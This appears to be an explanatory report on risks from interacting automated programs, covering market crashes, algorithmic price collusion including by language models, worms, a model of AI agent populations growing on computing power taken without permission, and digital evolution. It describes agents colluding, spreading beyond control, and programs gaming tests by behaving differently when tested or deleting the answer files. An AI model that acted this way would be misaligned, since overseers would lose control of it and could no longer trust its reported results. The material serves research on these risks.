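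More recent data are also evidence against a chain of reactions. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. About a third of the 2021 events fell on one day, 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares. A "short squeeze" was under way, in which a rising price forces people who have bet against a share to buy it back, pushing the price higher.

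Henrichs and colleagues found that the largest jumps tended to involve few shares. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened before an event began, and most events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when orders are scarce. This suggests that traders, whether people or programs, cancel their orders and leave a gap in prices, so that even an ordinary order makes the price jump. The evidence weakens the claim that the events come from machines competing with each other, but it does not rule out interaction. If one program cancels its orders because another has done so, the gap is a result of interaction. Only full records of orders and cancellations could show how often that happens.

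Studies that identify traders mostly find that fast programs worsen extreme price moves but don't start them. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found that high-frequency traders added to extreme price moves, but found no evidence that they set them off. They also warned that the results depend heavily on how researchers define an event. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* similarly found that fast traders worsened price falls, while slower traders stepped in to buy. A research note from the FCA, the British regulator, found that the firms that appeared to drive the moves in British shares in 2014 and 2015 traded mainly for clients.

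### Knight Capital, where one program failed

A trading disaster can also come from one firm's error rather than from interaction among programs. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new software to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused an old setting, which on the eighth server activated a disused program that could no longer detect when an order had been filled.

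Knight's system made about four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Other traders' programs took the other side of many of these trades, but they did not cause the error or spread it to another broker. The same fault would have cost Knight money in a market of human traders. A test of that one server could have caught the fault, whereas a test of the mutual fund's program in 2010 would have shown it working as its designers intended.

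The comparison also shows why financial losses are a poor measure of systemic risk. Knight needed a rescue from investors within days to stay in business, but the market kept working.

### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Pricing programs can do harm without any crash, by settling on high prices and keeping them there.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at high prices on their own. Two simulated firms sold similar products and repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each firm's program chose from 15 prices and could see only what both firms had charged in the previous round. It began with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate with its rival.

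The programs used a standard method called Q-learning. Each one kept a table with an estimate of how profitable each price would be, in the long run, after each pair of previous prices. That makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each round the program updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α controls how quickly the program learns, and δ, set at 0.95 in the main experiments, controls how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random price. It did this less often over time.

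Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0%, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit of a perfect cartel. The programs typically ended up between 70% and 90%. The figure fell as the number of firms rose, but with four firms it was still above 50%.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, making the first cut unprofitable, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. A cartel uses the same threat to deter its members from cutting prices, but here nobody had programmed it into either firm.

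The main criticism is that the programs took too long to learn, needing about 850,000 rounds on average for their behaviour to settle. Two petrol stations changing their prices every five minutes, day and night, would take about eight years to complete that many rounds, and oil prices and drivers' tastes would change in that time. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the programs learn and concluded that there was no immediate reason for alarm.

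A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first. But Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion broke down when programs were paired with rivals they had not trained with, because each had adapted to one particular opponent. Collusion persisted when the researchers limited the strategies the programs could use.

Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because firms rarely disclose what software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Stations with no nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting. Where two stations competed and only one adopted,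 margins did not change either. Where both adopted, margins rose by 28%.

This comes close to a test that keeps the machines the same and changes only their number. If the software simply helped a station charge more, it should also have raised prices at stations without competitors. The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits slow learning. However, the researchers could not see the software, and some of the stations they classed as adopters may not have used it. If both stations bought from the same supplier, the supplier's design could also have kept prices up without the programs learning from each other.

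The objection that pricing programs take too long to learn to collude has become weaker as programs have become more capable. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices. The models' training had already covered a good deal about business, and they reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Collusion of this kind needs at least two sellers, but how fast it develops depends on how capable each one is.

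### Wikipedia's bots

Unlike trading and pricing programs, which compete for money, Wikipedia's bots all work for the same encyclopedia, correcting links, fixing spelling and removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) measured how often they undid one another's work in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, a bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average over the ten years, compared with an average of three for human editors undoing one another. Some pairs of bots kept reversing each other for years.

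Bots make far more edits than people, which explains some of the difference. The count is also a flawed measure, because the study treated any edit that restored the exact text of an earlier version of a page as a reversal, whatever the reason.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined the edits and the discussions between the people who ran the bots. They found that most of the reversals were routine maintenance. For example, if editors rename an article, a bot might update an old link to point to the new title. If the editors change the name back a year later, a second bot might restore the original link. A count of reversals would record this as a conflict, even though both bots worked as intended.

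Real conflicts, such as two bots following different rules about the same kind of link, were rare, and the bots' operators usually resolved them. Wikipedia also requires approval before a bot can run. Many of the reversals involved links between articles on the same subject in different languages. In 2013 Wikipedia began keeping those links in one central database, so bots no longer had to edit them page by page.

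Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence that simple machines fall into destructive conflict, and better evidence that institutions can manage large numbers of them. But Wikipedia has advantages that most populations of machines lack. Every edit is public, anyone can reverse it, and the operators know how to reach one another.

### AI agents in financial markets

Financial authorities have begun to ask whether AI agents will bring these problems back in a worse form. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also worried that firms relying on a few similar models would all react the same way. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use, and pointed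 to the industry's dependence on a few suppliers.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extended the pricing experiments to financial markets. Its simulated traders used the same kind of learning and also came to collude without communicating. In some conditions they colluded through threats, like the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues. In others they colluded because they had all wrongly learned that aggressive trading is unprofitable. This second kind of collusion requires less sophistication, and better programs might learn to correct the mistake.

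Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, concentrate on common exposure. Writing in a personal capacity, the two Federal Reserve economists ask what happens when many firms use agents built on the same underlying AI model. A bank can normally reduce its risk by spreading it over many borrowers, because their troubles partly cancel out. A standard formula shows why this fails when the troubles share a cause. If N agents each make losses with variance σ², and any two agents' losses have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is

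σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

When ρ is 0.2, the variance is 28% of σ² with ten agents and just over 20% with a thousand. Adding more agents cannot reduce it below 20%. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor for the worst losses in their more elaborate model.

Interaction can add to this shared risk. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents may copy one another, and if they copy more under stress, they start to fail together even without a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee propose limiting dependence on any one AI model before trouble starts. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting their model to real data as the main open problem, so the paper shows how the risk could arise but not how large it is.

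### What trading halts can and cannot prevent

The five-second pause in 2010 is the best-known example of a successful halt. The E-mini stopped falling as soon as trading resumed. The pause gave buyers time to return and interrupted the loop between the fund's program and the fast traders. Other causes may have contributed to the recovery, but the fund's program was still selling, so the recovery can't be explained by the program having stopped.

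Regulators then introduced five-minute trading pauses for any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes. These pauses were in force when Knight Capital's system failed but did not end the episode, because most of the affected shares never moved 10% in that time. Such pauses would not affect pricing programs that keep prices steadily high.

Halting trading in one market can also push the problem into another. CME Group, the exchange operator that ran the E-mini market, gave an example from the 2010 crash. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares of the consulting firm Accenture, orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, where the shares sold for one cent while the E-mini was already rising. CME Group had an interest in drawing attention to other exchanges' problems, but the regulators also called for better coordination between markets.

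Coordinated rules can have side effects. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth when some of the shares it held were not trading, so many were unwilling to buy. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets twice in its first week, the second time less than half an hour after they opened. Many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the rule could stop trading, and the authorities suspended it.

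The speed of a crash also limits how well people or automatic halts can stop it. According to a study that the UK Government published as part of a review of computer trading, the 2010 crash lasted minutes, long enough in principle for a person to press a stop button. Nobody can do that in a crash that lasts half a second. An automatic halt can react that quickly, but some trades will already have gone through.

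A stock exchange can cancel trades afterwards, as exchanges did with the strangest ones in 2010. AI agents may take actions that nobody can cancel, such as sending money abroad to a thief who withdraws it at once. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if an agent can complete such an action before any check can intervene, monitoring the agent while it runs will not reduce the risk. A bank would have to deny the agent the power to make the payment or require a delay before the money leaves.

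## Programs that copy themselves: when a population grows and when it dies out

When a stock exchange halts trading, the number of trading programs stays the same until it reopens, but a worm's copies keep making copies while people decide what to do. Three worm outbreaks between 1988 and 2017 show how quickly a population of programs can grow and why each one stopped growing.

### Three worms

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris began to copy itself across the early internet. Within 24 hours it had infected an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers, according to the FBI's history page *The Morris Worm*. Much of the harm came from repeated infections, which left many machines running so many copies that they could do little else. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) records that the load on one University of Utah machine, a measure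 of how many programs were waiting to run, rose to 100. The normal load for such a machine was below 10.

People ended the outbreak by hand. Less than 12 hours after the worm appeared, a group at Berkeley had published steps to stop it spreading. Administrators elsewhere shared further fixes by email, and the final patches went out about two days after the start. Some sites disconnected from the network, but this also cut them off from the instructions. The worm also slowed the response. An anonymous warning posted at 3:34 a.m., with brief advice on how to stop the worm, took well over 24 hours to get through the overloaded network. At Purdue University, Spafford could not at first open an emailed warning because the machines there were too busy running the worm.

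The Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread too fast for any of this. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm actually infected at least 75,000 machines, and it reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes and would have taken about ten hours to grow as much.

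Slammer's traffic clogged networks, although the worm contained no instructions to damage anything. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that in Bellevue, Washington, the terminals that emergency call handlers used to enter data stopped working. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for network capacity, and it ended when almost no uninfected vulnerable machines remained. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came too late to limit the spread. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but the owners of the infected machines had not installed it.

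NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, infected fewer machines but cost far more. The White House blamed the Russian military and called it the "most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) estimates the damage at $10 billion. The worm was meant to paralyse Ukrainian organisations by making their data unreadable, and it reached large foreign companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and reported infections in 64 other countries. The company later put the worldwide total below 20,000, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. That figure may be too low. The shipping company Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs, though some may not have been infected.

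Most of the measured losses fell on companies that the worm did not infect. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight large listed companies that the worm hit directly, which reported costs of about $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, their customers lost another $7.3 billion because deliveries and services stopped. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The paper found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. Looser connections inside a company also limited losses. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its computer systems were not fully integrated.

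The security company Emsisoft's *Petya ransomware analysis* reported that NotPetya infections levelled off within 24 hours. Researchers at the security company Symantec told the technology news site eWEEK that the spread was limited because the worm searched mainly for machines on the same local network and most computers already had the relevant fix.

The copies of these worms followed fixed instructions written by people and learned nothing, so the last copy was no better at spreading than the first. The worms still spread fast enough, and in large enough numbers, to cause serious disruption. In all three cases, the spread stopped within days and the networks recovered.

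### When each copy works alone

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) offers a simple mathematical model of whether a population of AI agents would also stop. The model's agents obtain computing power without permission and use it to run more agents. The model's first version, in which each agent works alone, also describes the early stages of a worm.

The model counts "units", which are running AI systems that can help add others. A copied file on a disk is therefore not a unit. A program that directs several helpers counts as one unit if the program and its helpers act as a single system. New units need not be exact copies, because a population can also grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running.

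Time passes in rounds, each as long as one attempt to add units. The model uses four quantities:

- N is the number of units.
- q is the chance that one unit's attempt succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of units that a success adds.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of units lost in each round, for example because someone shuts them down or they run out of money.

If every unit makes its own attempt, the population gains κqN units per round on average and loses μN. The expected change is

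κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if κq is greater than μ, which is the same as

q > μ/κ

N does not appear in this condition. A larger population makes more attempts but loses proportionally more units. Suppose a success adds half a unit on average, and 10% of units disappear each round. Then μ/κ is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a thousand units gain 25 and lose 100, while ten thousand gain 250 and lose 1,000. Both populations shrink by 7.5% per round. If the chance of success rises to 25%, both grow.

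The same condition follows from the reproduction number, which is the average number of units that one unit adds over its lifetime. A unit with a probability μ of being removed each round lasts 1/μ rounds on average, so a 10% risk gives an average lifetime of ten rounds. The unit adds κq units per round, or κq/μ over its lifetime, and the population grows only if this number is more than one.

A worm that meets the condition can therefore start from a single machine. The condition can also stop holding during an outbreak. As Slammer spread, more of its attempts reached machines it had already infected, so q fell. In 1988 administrators removed copies of the worm, which raised μ, while closing the openings that let it in, which lowered q. NotPetya's q probably fell as its copies ran out of uninfected machines on their local networks.

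### When copies work together

Worm copies do not help one another, whereas AI agents can divide up a task and share what they find. In the second version of the model, all N units work on one joint attempt each round. It succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with N, and a success adds κ units for every existing member. The expected change per round is now

N(κp(N) − μ)

The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. This is the earlier condition, except that the left side now depends on the population's size. The size at which p(N) equals μ/κ is the critical population size. A population of identical agents shrinks below this size and grows above it, even though no agent has become more capable.

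If animals depend on one another strongly enough, a population that becomes too small will die out even in a place where a large one would thrive. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in water containing silver particles survived longer in a group than alone.

To find the critical size, the model needs a formula for p(N). Crawley and Tanaka treat a joint attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions, much like a search for the way out of a maze. They assume that each further level of the search resolves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail. If d is the number of extra levels that a group can search compared with a single agent, and p₁ is the single agent's chance of success, the group's chance of failure is

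(1 − p₁) × e^(−ρd)

where ρ (rho) measures how much each level helps. But searching deeper gets expensive. If every junction in the maze leads to B new corridors, each extra level multiplies the work by about B. A group that does N times as much useful work as one agent can therefore search only

d = ln N / ln B

levels deeper. Putting this into the first expression gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × N^(−β), where β = ρ / ln B

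The exponent β, the collaboration gain, measures how much a group benefits from extra members. Each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by the same percentage. The general formula starts from a group of any tested size instead of a single agent.

Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical size:

N_crit = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

This holds only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise the population would shrink even if every attempt succeeded. The formula for p(N) is one reasonable choice among several. It assumes that each level resolves the same fraction of the remaining cases, and Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that searching does not guarantee this.

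### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a single agent has a 5% chance of success and β is 0.05, so that

p(N) = 1 − 0.95 × N^(−0.05)

Suppose also that κ is 0.5. The table shows the average change in population per round if defenders remove 10% of the agents each round (μ/κ = 0.2) and if they remove 20% (μ/κ = 0.4).

| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Change with 10% removed | Change with 20% removed |
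|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | −7.5% | −17.5% |
| 16 | 17.3% | −1.4% | −11.4% |
| 100 | 24.5% | +2.3% | −7.7% |
| 1,000 | 32.7% | +6.4% | −3.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.1% | +10.0% | +0.03% |

With 10% removed, the critical size is (0.95/0.8)^20, or about 31 agents. With 20% removed, it is (0.95/0.6)^20, or about 9,800.

A laboratory that tested up to 16 of these agents would see the population shrink at every size and might conclude that it could never grow. With the slower removal, a group twice as large would grow. Crawley and Tanaka give a similar example, in which a population of 16 shrinks but the critical size is about 463. The tests in these examples are accurate, but it is a mistake to assume that a result for 16 agents also applies to 500.

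Doubling the removal rate from 10% to 20% raises the critical size about 315 times. At 30%, the critical size is about 33 million, and at 50% no population can grow. The effect is so large because β is small, which means each doubling of the population improves its chances only slightly, and it takes many doublings to make up for the extra losses.

When β is small, modest improvements in the agents can also greatly reduce the critical size. With 20% removed, raising a single agent's chance of success from 5% to 10% cuts the critical size from about 9,800 to 3,300. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.1 instead cuts it to 99. A critical size estimated for one generation of AI models may be far too high for the next.

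The critical size is also less sharp than the formula suggests, because the formula describes an average. Suppose 100 agents have a 20% chance of success each round, and defenders remove 10%. On average the population stays level. But a joint attempt helps either everyone or no one, so the population grows to 140 after a success and falls to 90 after a failure. After five rounds with one success, which is typical, it would be about 92. Most populations slowly shrink, while occasional runs of successes keep the average level. A population slightly above the critical size could therefore still die out, and one slightly below it could grow past it after a few lucky rounds.

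### Do the assumptions hold?

The model assumes that resources never run out, which was not entirely true for any of the three worms. Slammer used up most of the vulnerable machines in ten minutes. AI agents would probably run short sooner, because a worm can run on almost any machine with the right flaw, whereas the strongest AI models need expensive hardware or an account that someone pays for and can close. A shortage may only limit how large the population becomes, but if there are resources for fewer agents than the critical size, the population never starts to grow. In the example with 20% removed, a population with room for only 5,000 agents would shrink at any size.

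Another assumption is that the fraction of agents lost stays the same as the population grows. Larger populations may be easier to notice. The Morris worm, for instance, was noticed because it overloaded its hosts. Suppose defenders in the example remove 10% of the agents per round while there are fewer than 1,000, and 20% once there are more. A population of 100 would then tend to grow to about 1,000 and stay near that size, because it would shrink whenever it exceeded 1,000. But a large population might instead overwhelm the people trying to remove it, as the Morris worm did when its traffic delayed the warnings. The fraction lost would then fall as the population grew, and growth would speed up.

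Unlimited growth in the model also requires the benefits of a success to grow with the population. The model assumes that after a joint success, every member can add units. If a success instead gave the group one stolen account with room for 50 more agents, the population could gain at most 50 agents per round, while its losses would keep rising with its size. At a removal rate of 10% per round, a population of 500 would lose 50 agents per round, so it could not keep growing beyond that size, however much its members collaborated.

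Finally, the basic model assumes full collaboration, in which twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. In practice, agents may repeat one another's work or wait for a shared coordinator. Crawley and Tanaka try several alternatives on their example with a critical size of 463:

- If useful work grows more slowly than the population, the critical size can rise to about 1,700.
- If a bottleneck limits the group's total work, the critical size rises to about 550. With a slightly lower β, no population can grow.
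- If extra agents eventually get in one another's way, the population grows only between about 760 and 2,600 agents. Larger populations shrink, like smaller ones.

There is little evidence about which of these is closest to reality. Crawley and Tanaka use results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Larger groups did better on both tests, one of software security and one of difficult web searches. The formula fits the results reasonably well, but each curve rests on only three group sizes, and many other curves would fit as well. Neither test measured whether agents could add working members to a population. In a study by Zhan and colleagues that the paper cites, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, but the task was to reproduce existing software.

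In the security test, the fitted value of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents were set to do. With the other numbers in the 20%-removed example unchanged, the critical size is about 96 million at the low end of this range and 780 at the high end. We therefore cannot tell from the existing measurements whether a population could reach the critical size or whether that size is far larger than any population people could run.

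The values of κ and μ are even less certain. The paper has no measurements of either for AI agents, and both depend as much on the agents' surroundings as on the agents themselves. For example, a company that checks its accounts every hour will remove intruders faster than one that waits for the monthly bill. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim to show that any current population is close to takeoff. They call the model a toy theory, meant to make the assumptions explicit so that others can test them.

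In this model, the number of agents can matter even when their abilities stay fixed, but ability still matters because β depends on how well each agent can collaborate. If β stayed at 0.05, the formula would give a finite critical size even for agents with no chance of succeeding alone. Heating controllers also never succeed alone, but their β is zero because they cannot divide up a search or use one another's discoveries, so ten thousand of them would do no better. The threshold in this model therefore arises only among agents that are good enough at working together, whereas a worm needs no such ability because its copies can spread alone.

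### Enlarging populations gradually

Crawley and Tanaka recommend "population pacing", in which AI developers increase the number of agents in steps and take measurements at each step. Developers would start with a small group in a controlled environment, measure how often it succeeds at the tasks needed to add members, and then repeat the test with a larger group. They would also measure how many new agents a success could support and how quickly defenders remove unauthorised ones. They would then estimate the critical size from these figures and keep the deployed population below it. Each new generation of models would need new estimates.

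Testing of this kind, which they call "ecological red teaming", would check whether a group of agents could change its own size. Most existing tests of groups keep the number of agents fixed and look for bad behaviour within the group. Much remains to be tested. OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results for groups on security-related tasks only go up to 16 agents. The two figures come from different kinds of work, so the gap does not show that the larger group was dangerous.

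Testing in steps also makes the estimate more reliable. In the illustrative example with 20% removed, the true critical size is about 9,800. Suppose a developer knows that one agent succeeds 5% of the time and measures the success rate of a group of 16 to within two percentage points. The estimated critical size could then be anywhere from 2,500 to 66,000. Testing 1,000 agents with the same margin of error narrows the range to between 4,700 and 23,000. That is still wide, so a cautious developer would stay well below 4,700 until they had run a larger test.

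These ranges assume that the formula is right. If the agents become much better at collaborating once there are several thousand of them, developers will not see this in results from smaller groups. In the safer form of the proposal, which relies less on the formula, developers would refuse to deploy more agents than they had already tested under controlled conditions. Testing large groups would be expensive, and the test environment would need to be secure enough to contain a population that started to grow.

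Pacing also works only if the people running the agents take part, so it would not restrain a criminal group that runs its own copies of a freely available model. Companies that rent out computing power could still make growth harder by finding and removing unauthorised agents sooner. They could do this without knowing the critical size, and if β is small, even a modest increase in the removal rate could raise that size a great deal.

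## Natural selection among programs

A population of worms can grow, but it doesn't get better at growing, because every copy is the same. If the copies differ, natural selection can change the population from one generation to the next. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for this, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*:

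- **Variation:** members of the population differ from one another.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members.
- **Differences in reproduction:** some variants leave more offspring than others.

The conditions don't mention genes or living things, and they don't require new variants to arise at random.

Suppose a population contains two variants of a program, A and B, and each makes exact copies of itself. If W_A and W_B are the average numbers of copies they leave, and p is A's share of the population, then A's share in the next generation is

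p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

Suppose program A leaves 1.05 copies per generation on average, program B leaves 1, and A starts with 1% of the population. After one generation, A's share is about 1.05%, a change nobody would notice. After 200 generations, A makes up almost all of the population.

| Generation | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share | 1% | 10% | 57% | 94% | 99.4% |

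If a generation lasts 25 years, this takes 5,000 years. If it lasts a minute, it takes less than three and a half hours.

Only the ratio of the two copying rates affects the shares. If A left 0.84 copies and B left 0.8, the table would be the same, but the population would die out because both reproduction numbers are below one. Copying errors can also erase A's advantage. If 5% of A's copies came out as B, A would leave only 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 copies of itself, slightly fewer than B's 1.

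Selection can also make new traits more likely to appear. A change that is useful only in A might arise once in every 10,000 copies. In a population of 10,000 programs, it would turn up in A about once every 100 generations when A made up 1% of the population, and about once per generation when A made up 99%.

### Clear and marginal cases

Godfrey-Smith treats the difference between clear and marginal cases of natural selection as a matter of degree. A case is clearer when new variants arise without direction, small improvements can accumulate, and successful variants spread by reproducing. Most familiar software is a marginal case by these standards.

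| | Source of new variants | How successful variants spread | Do small improvements accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer virus | A person rewrites it | It copies itself | Only if someone builds on an earlier version |
| Software fork (a copy of a program's code that other developers change separately) | Developers edit the code | People choose to use it | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model (a copy of an AI model that someone trains further) | A developer trains it on new examples | People choose to use it | Yes, if others train it again |

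In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) calls computer viruses a marginal case of natural selection, because the most infectious ones survive but they often don't mutate and a person designed them. Forks and fine-tuned models vary much more, but they depend on people to change and copy them.

It can also be hard to tell which program is the parent of which, for example when developers merge two forks or train one model on another's answers. Godfrey-Smith (2009) points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that we can't speak of heredity without identifying parents. Programs that are only a marginal case of natural selection can still do harm, as the Slammer worm did without evolving at all.

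### Tierra

Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built to study evolution, is a much clearer case. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). This ancestor located markers at its own beginning and end, subtracted their positions to find its length, reserved a free block of memory that long, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then began to run as well.

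All the programs shared a memory of 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the "soup", and took turns using the processor. Any program could read and run another's instructions, but none could overwrite another's block of memory. Some 375 programs filled 80% of the memory in about 400,000 steps, or two minutes on Ray's laptop.

From then on, a routine called the reaper removed programs to make room. New programs joined the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always removed the program at the top. A program moved up when one of its instructions failed, and down when it succeeded at certain difficult instructions. Old and faulty programs therefore tended to be removed first.

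Tierra also flipped a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 of the ancestor's copies contained an error. It occasionally flipped bits elsewhere in memory.

One such flip turned a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The altered program calculated its length as 45 and produced offspring that lacked the instructions for copying. These offspring could reproduce only near an ordinary program, where their search for the missing instructions led them to run their neighbour's. These parasites had less to copy, so they spread faster than their hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying instructions within reach, and their errors moved them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle repeated.

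Other forms followed in various runs:

- Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. A parasite of 51 instructions later got past this resistance.
- Some programs turned parasitism around. When a parasite ran their copying instructions, they replaced its record of what to copy with their own position and length, so it produced copies of them from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction.
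- Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only next to similar programs, which let them be shorter.
- Programs of 27 instructions settled between these cooperating neighbours and took control as it passed from one to the other.

Ray designed only the ancestor program in Tierra. None of the later programs could learn or plan, and a 45-instruction parasite was incomplete and harmless on its own. Parasitism arose from interactions among the programs rather than from any individual program's abilities.

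Programs that left more copies became more common, without anyone scoring them. What helped a program leave copies depended partly on the other programs around it. Ray still influenced the outcome by setting the rules. For example, equal turns on the processor favoured short programs. In long runs where processor time was proportional to length, programs of 400 to 800 instructions eventually took over.

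### Passing the test without doing the task

In Avida, a later system of the same kind, programs can speed up their own copying by performing certain tasks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He wanted to study how they came to withstand harmful mutations, and faster copying would have made the results harder to interpret.

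Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it.

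Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some programs now performed the speed-up tasks only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

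The filter removed fast programs except those that happened to behave differently during the test, so those were the fast programs that multiplied, although they had no awareness of being tested.

People can also choose what to select for and get something they didn't want. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, scoring them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

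The other case involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, which changed the environment for the whole population. With nothing to compare against, the scoring software gave full marks to that program and to all the others.

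Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. But they believe the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. In all three cases the researchers could see the problem, change the rules and start again, which would be harder with a population that had spread beyond a laboratory.

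### Why most software does not evolve

There are three reasons to doubt that ordinary software would behave like Tierra.

Tierra was unusually tolerant of errors. Ray gave its language only 32 instructions, with no numbers attached to them, so a random change to one instruction always produced another valid one. By contrast, a version of the language used in Core Wars, a game in which programs fight for memory, has ten basic instructions, but the numbers attached to them bring the total to about 100 billion. Tierra's programs also located code by searching for a matching pattern instead of going to an exact address. This made them less sensitive to errors and let parasites find their neighbours' copying instructions.

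Ordinary code is far more fragile. Ray called it "brittle" because almost none of the possible sequences of instructions form a working program, and a random change is almost certain to break one that does. Ray noted that computer viruses and worms could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve. Even so, Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because evolving programs could be hard to eradicate from a real one. Fragility also depends on how the code is changed. GenProg, which used tests to pick out the changes that worked, often repaired ordinary programs.

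Evolution in these systems also tends to slow down or stop. In Ray's longest runs, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. Larger programs then took over within one or two million steps, but Ray never saw another change on that scale. Two populations died out after their programs grew about tenfold while the error rate stayed the same. At 1,400 instructions, the top of their size range, a program would have averaged 0.6 to 1.4 errors per copy, so many offspring would have differed from their parents.

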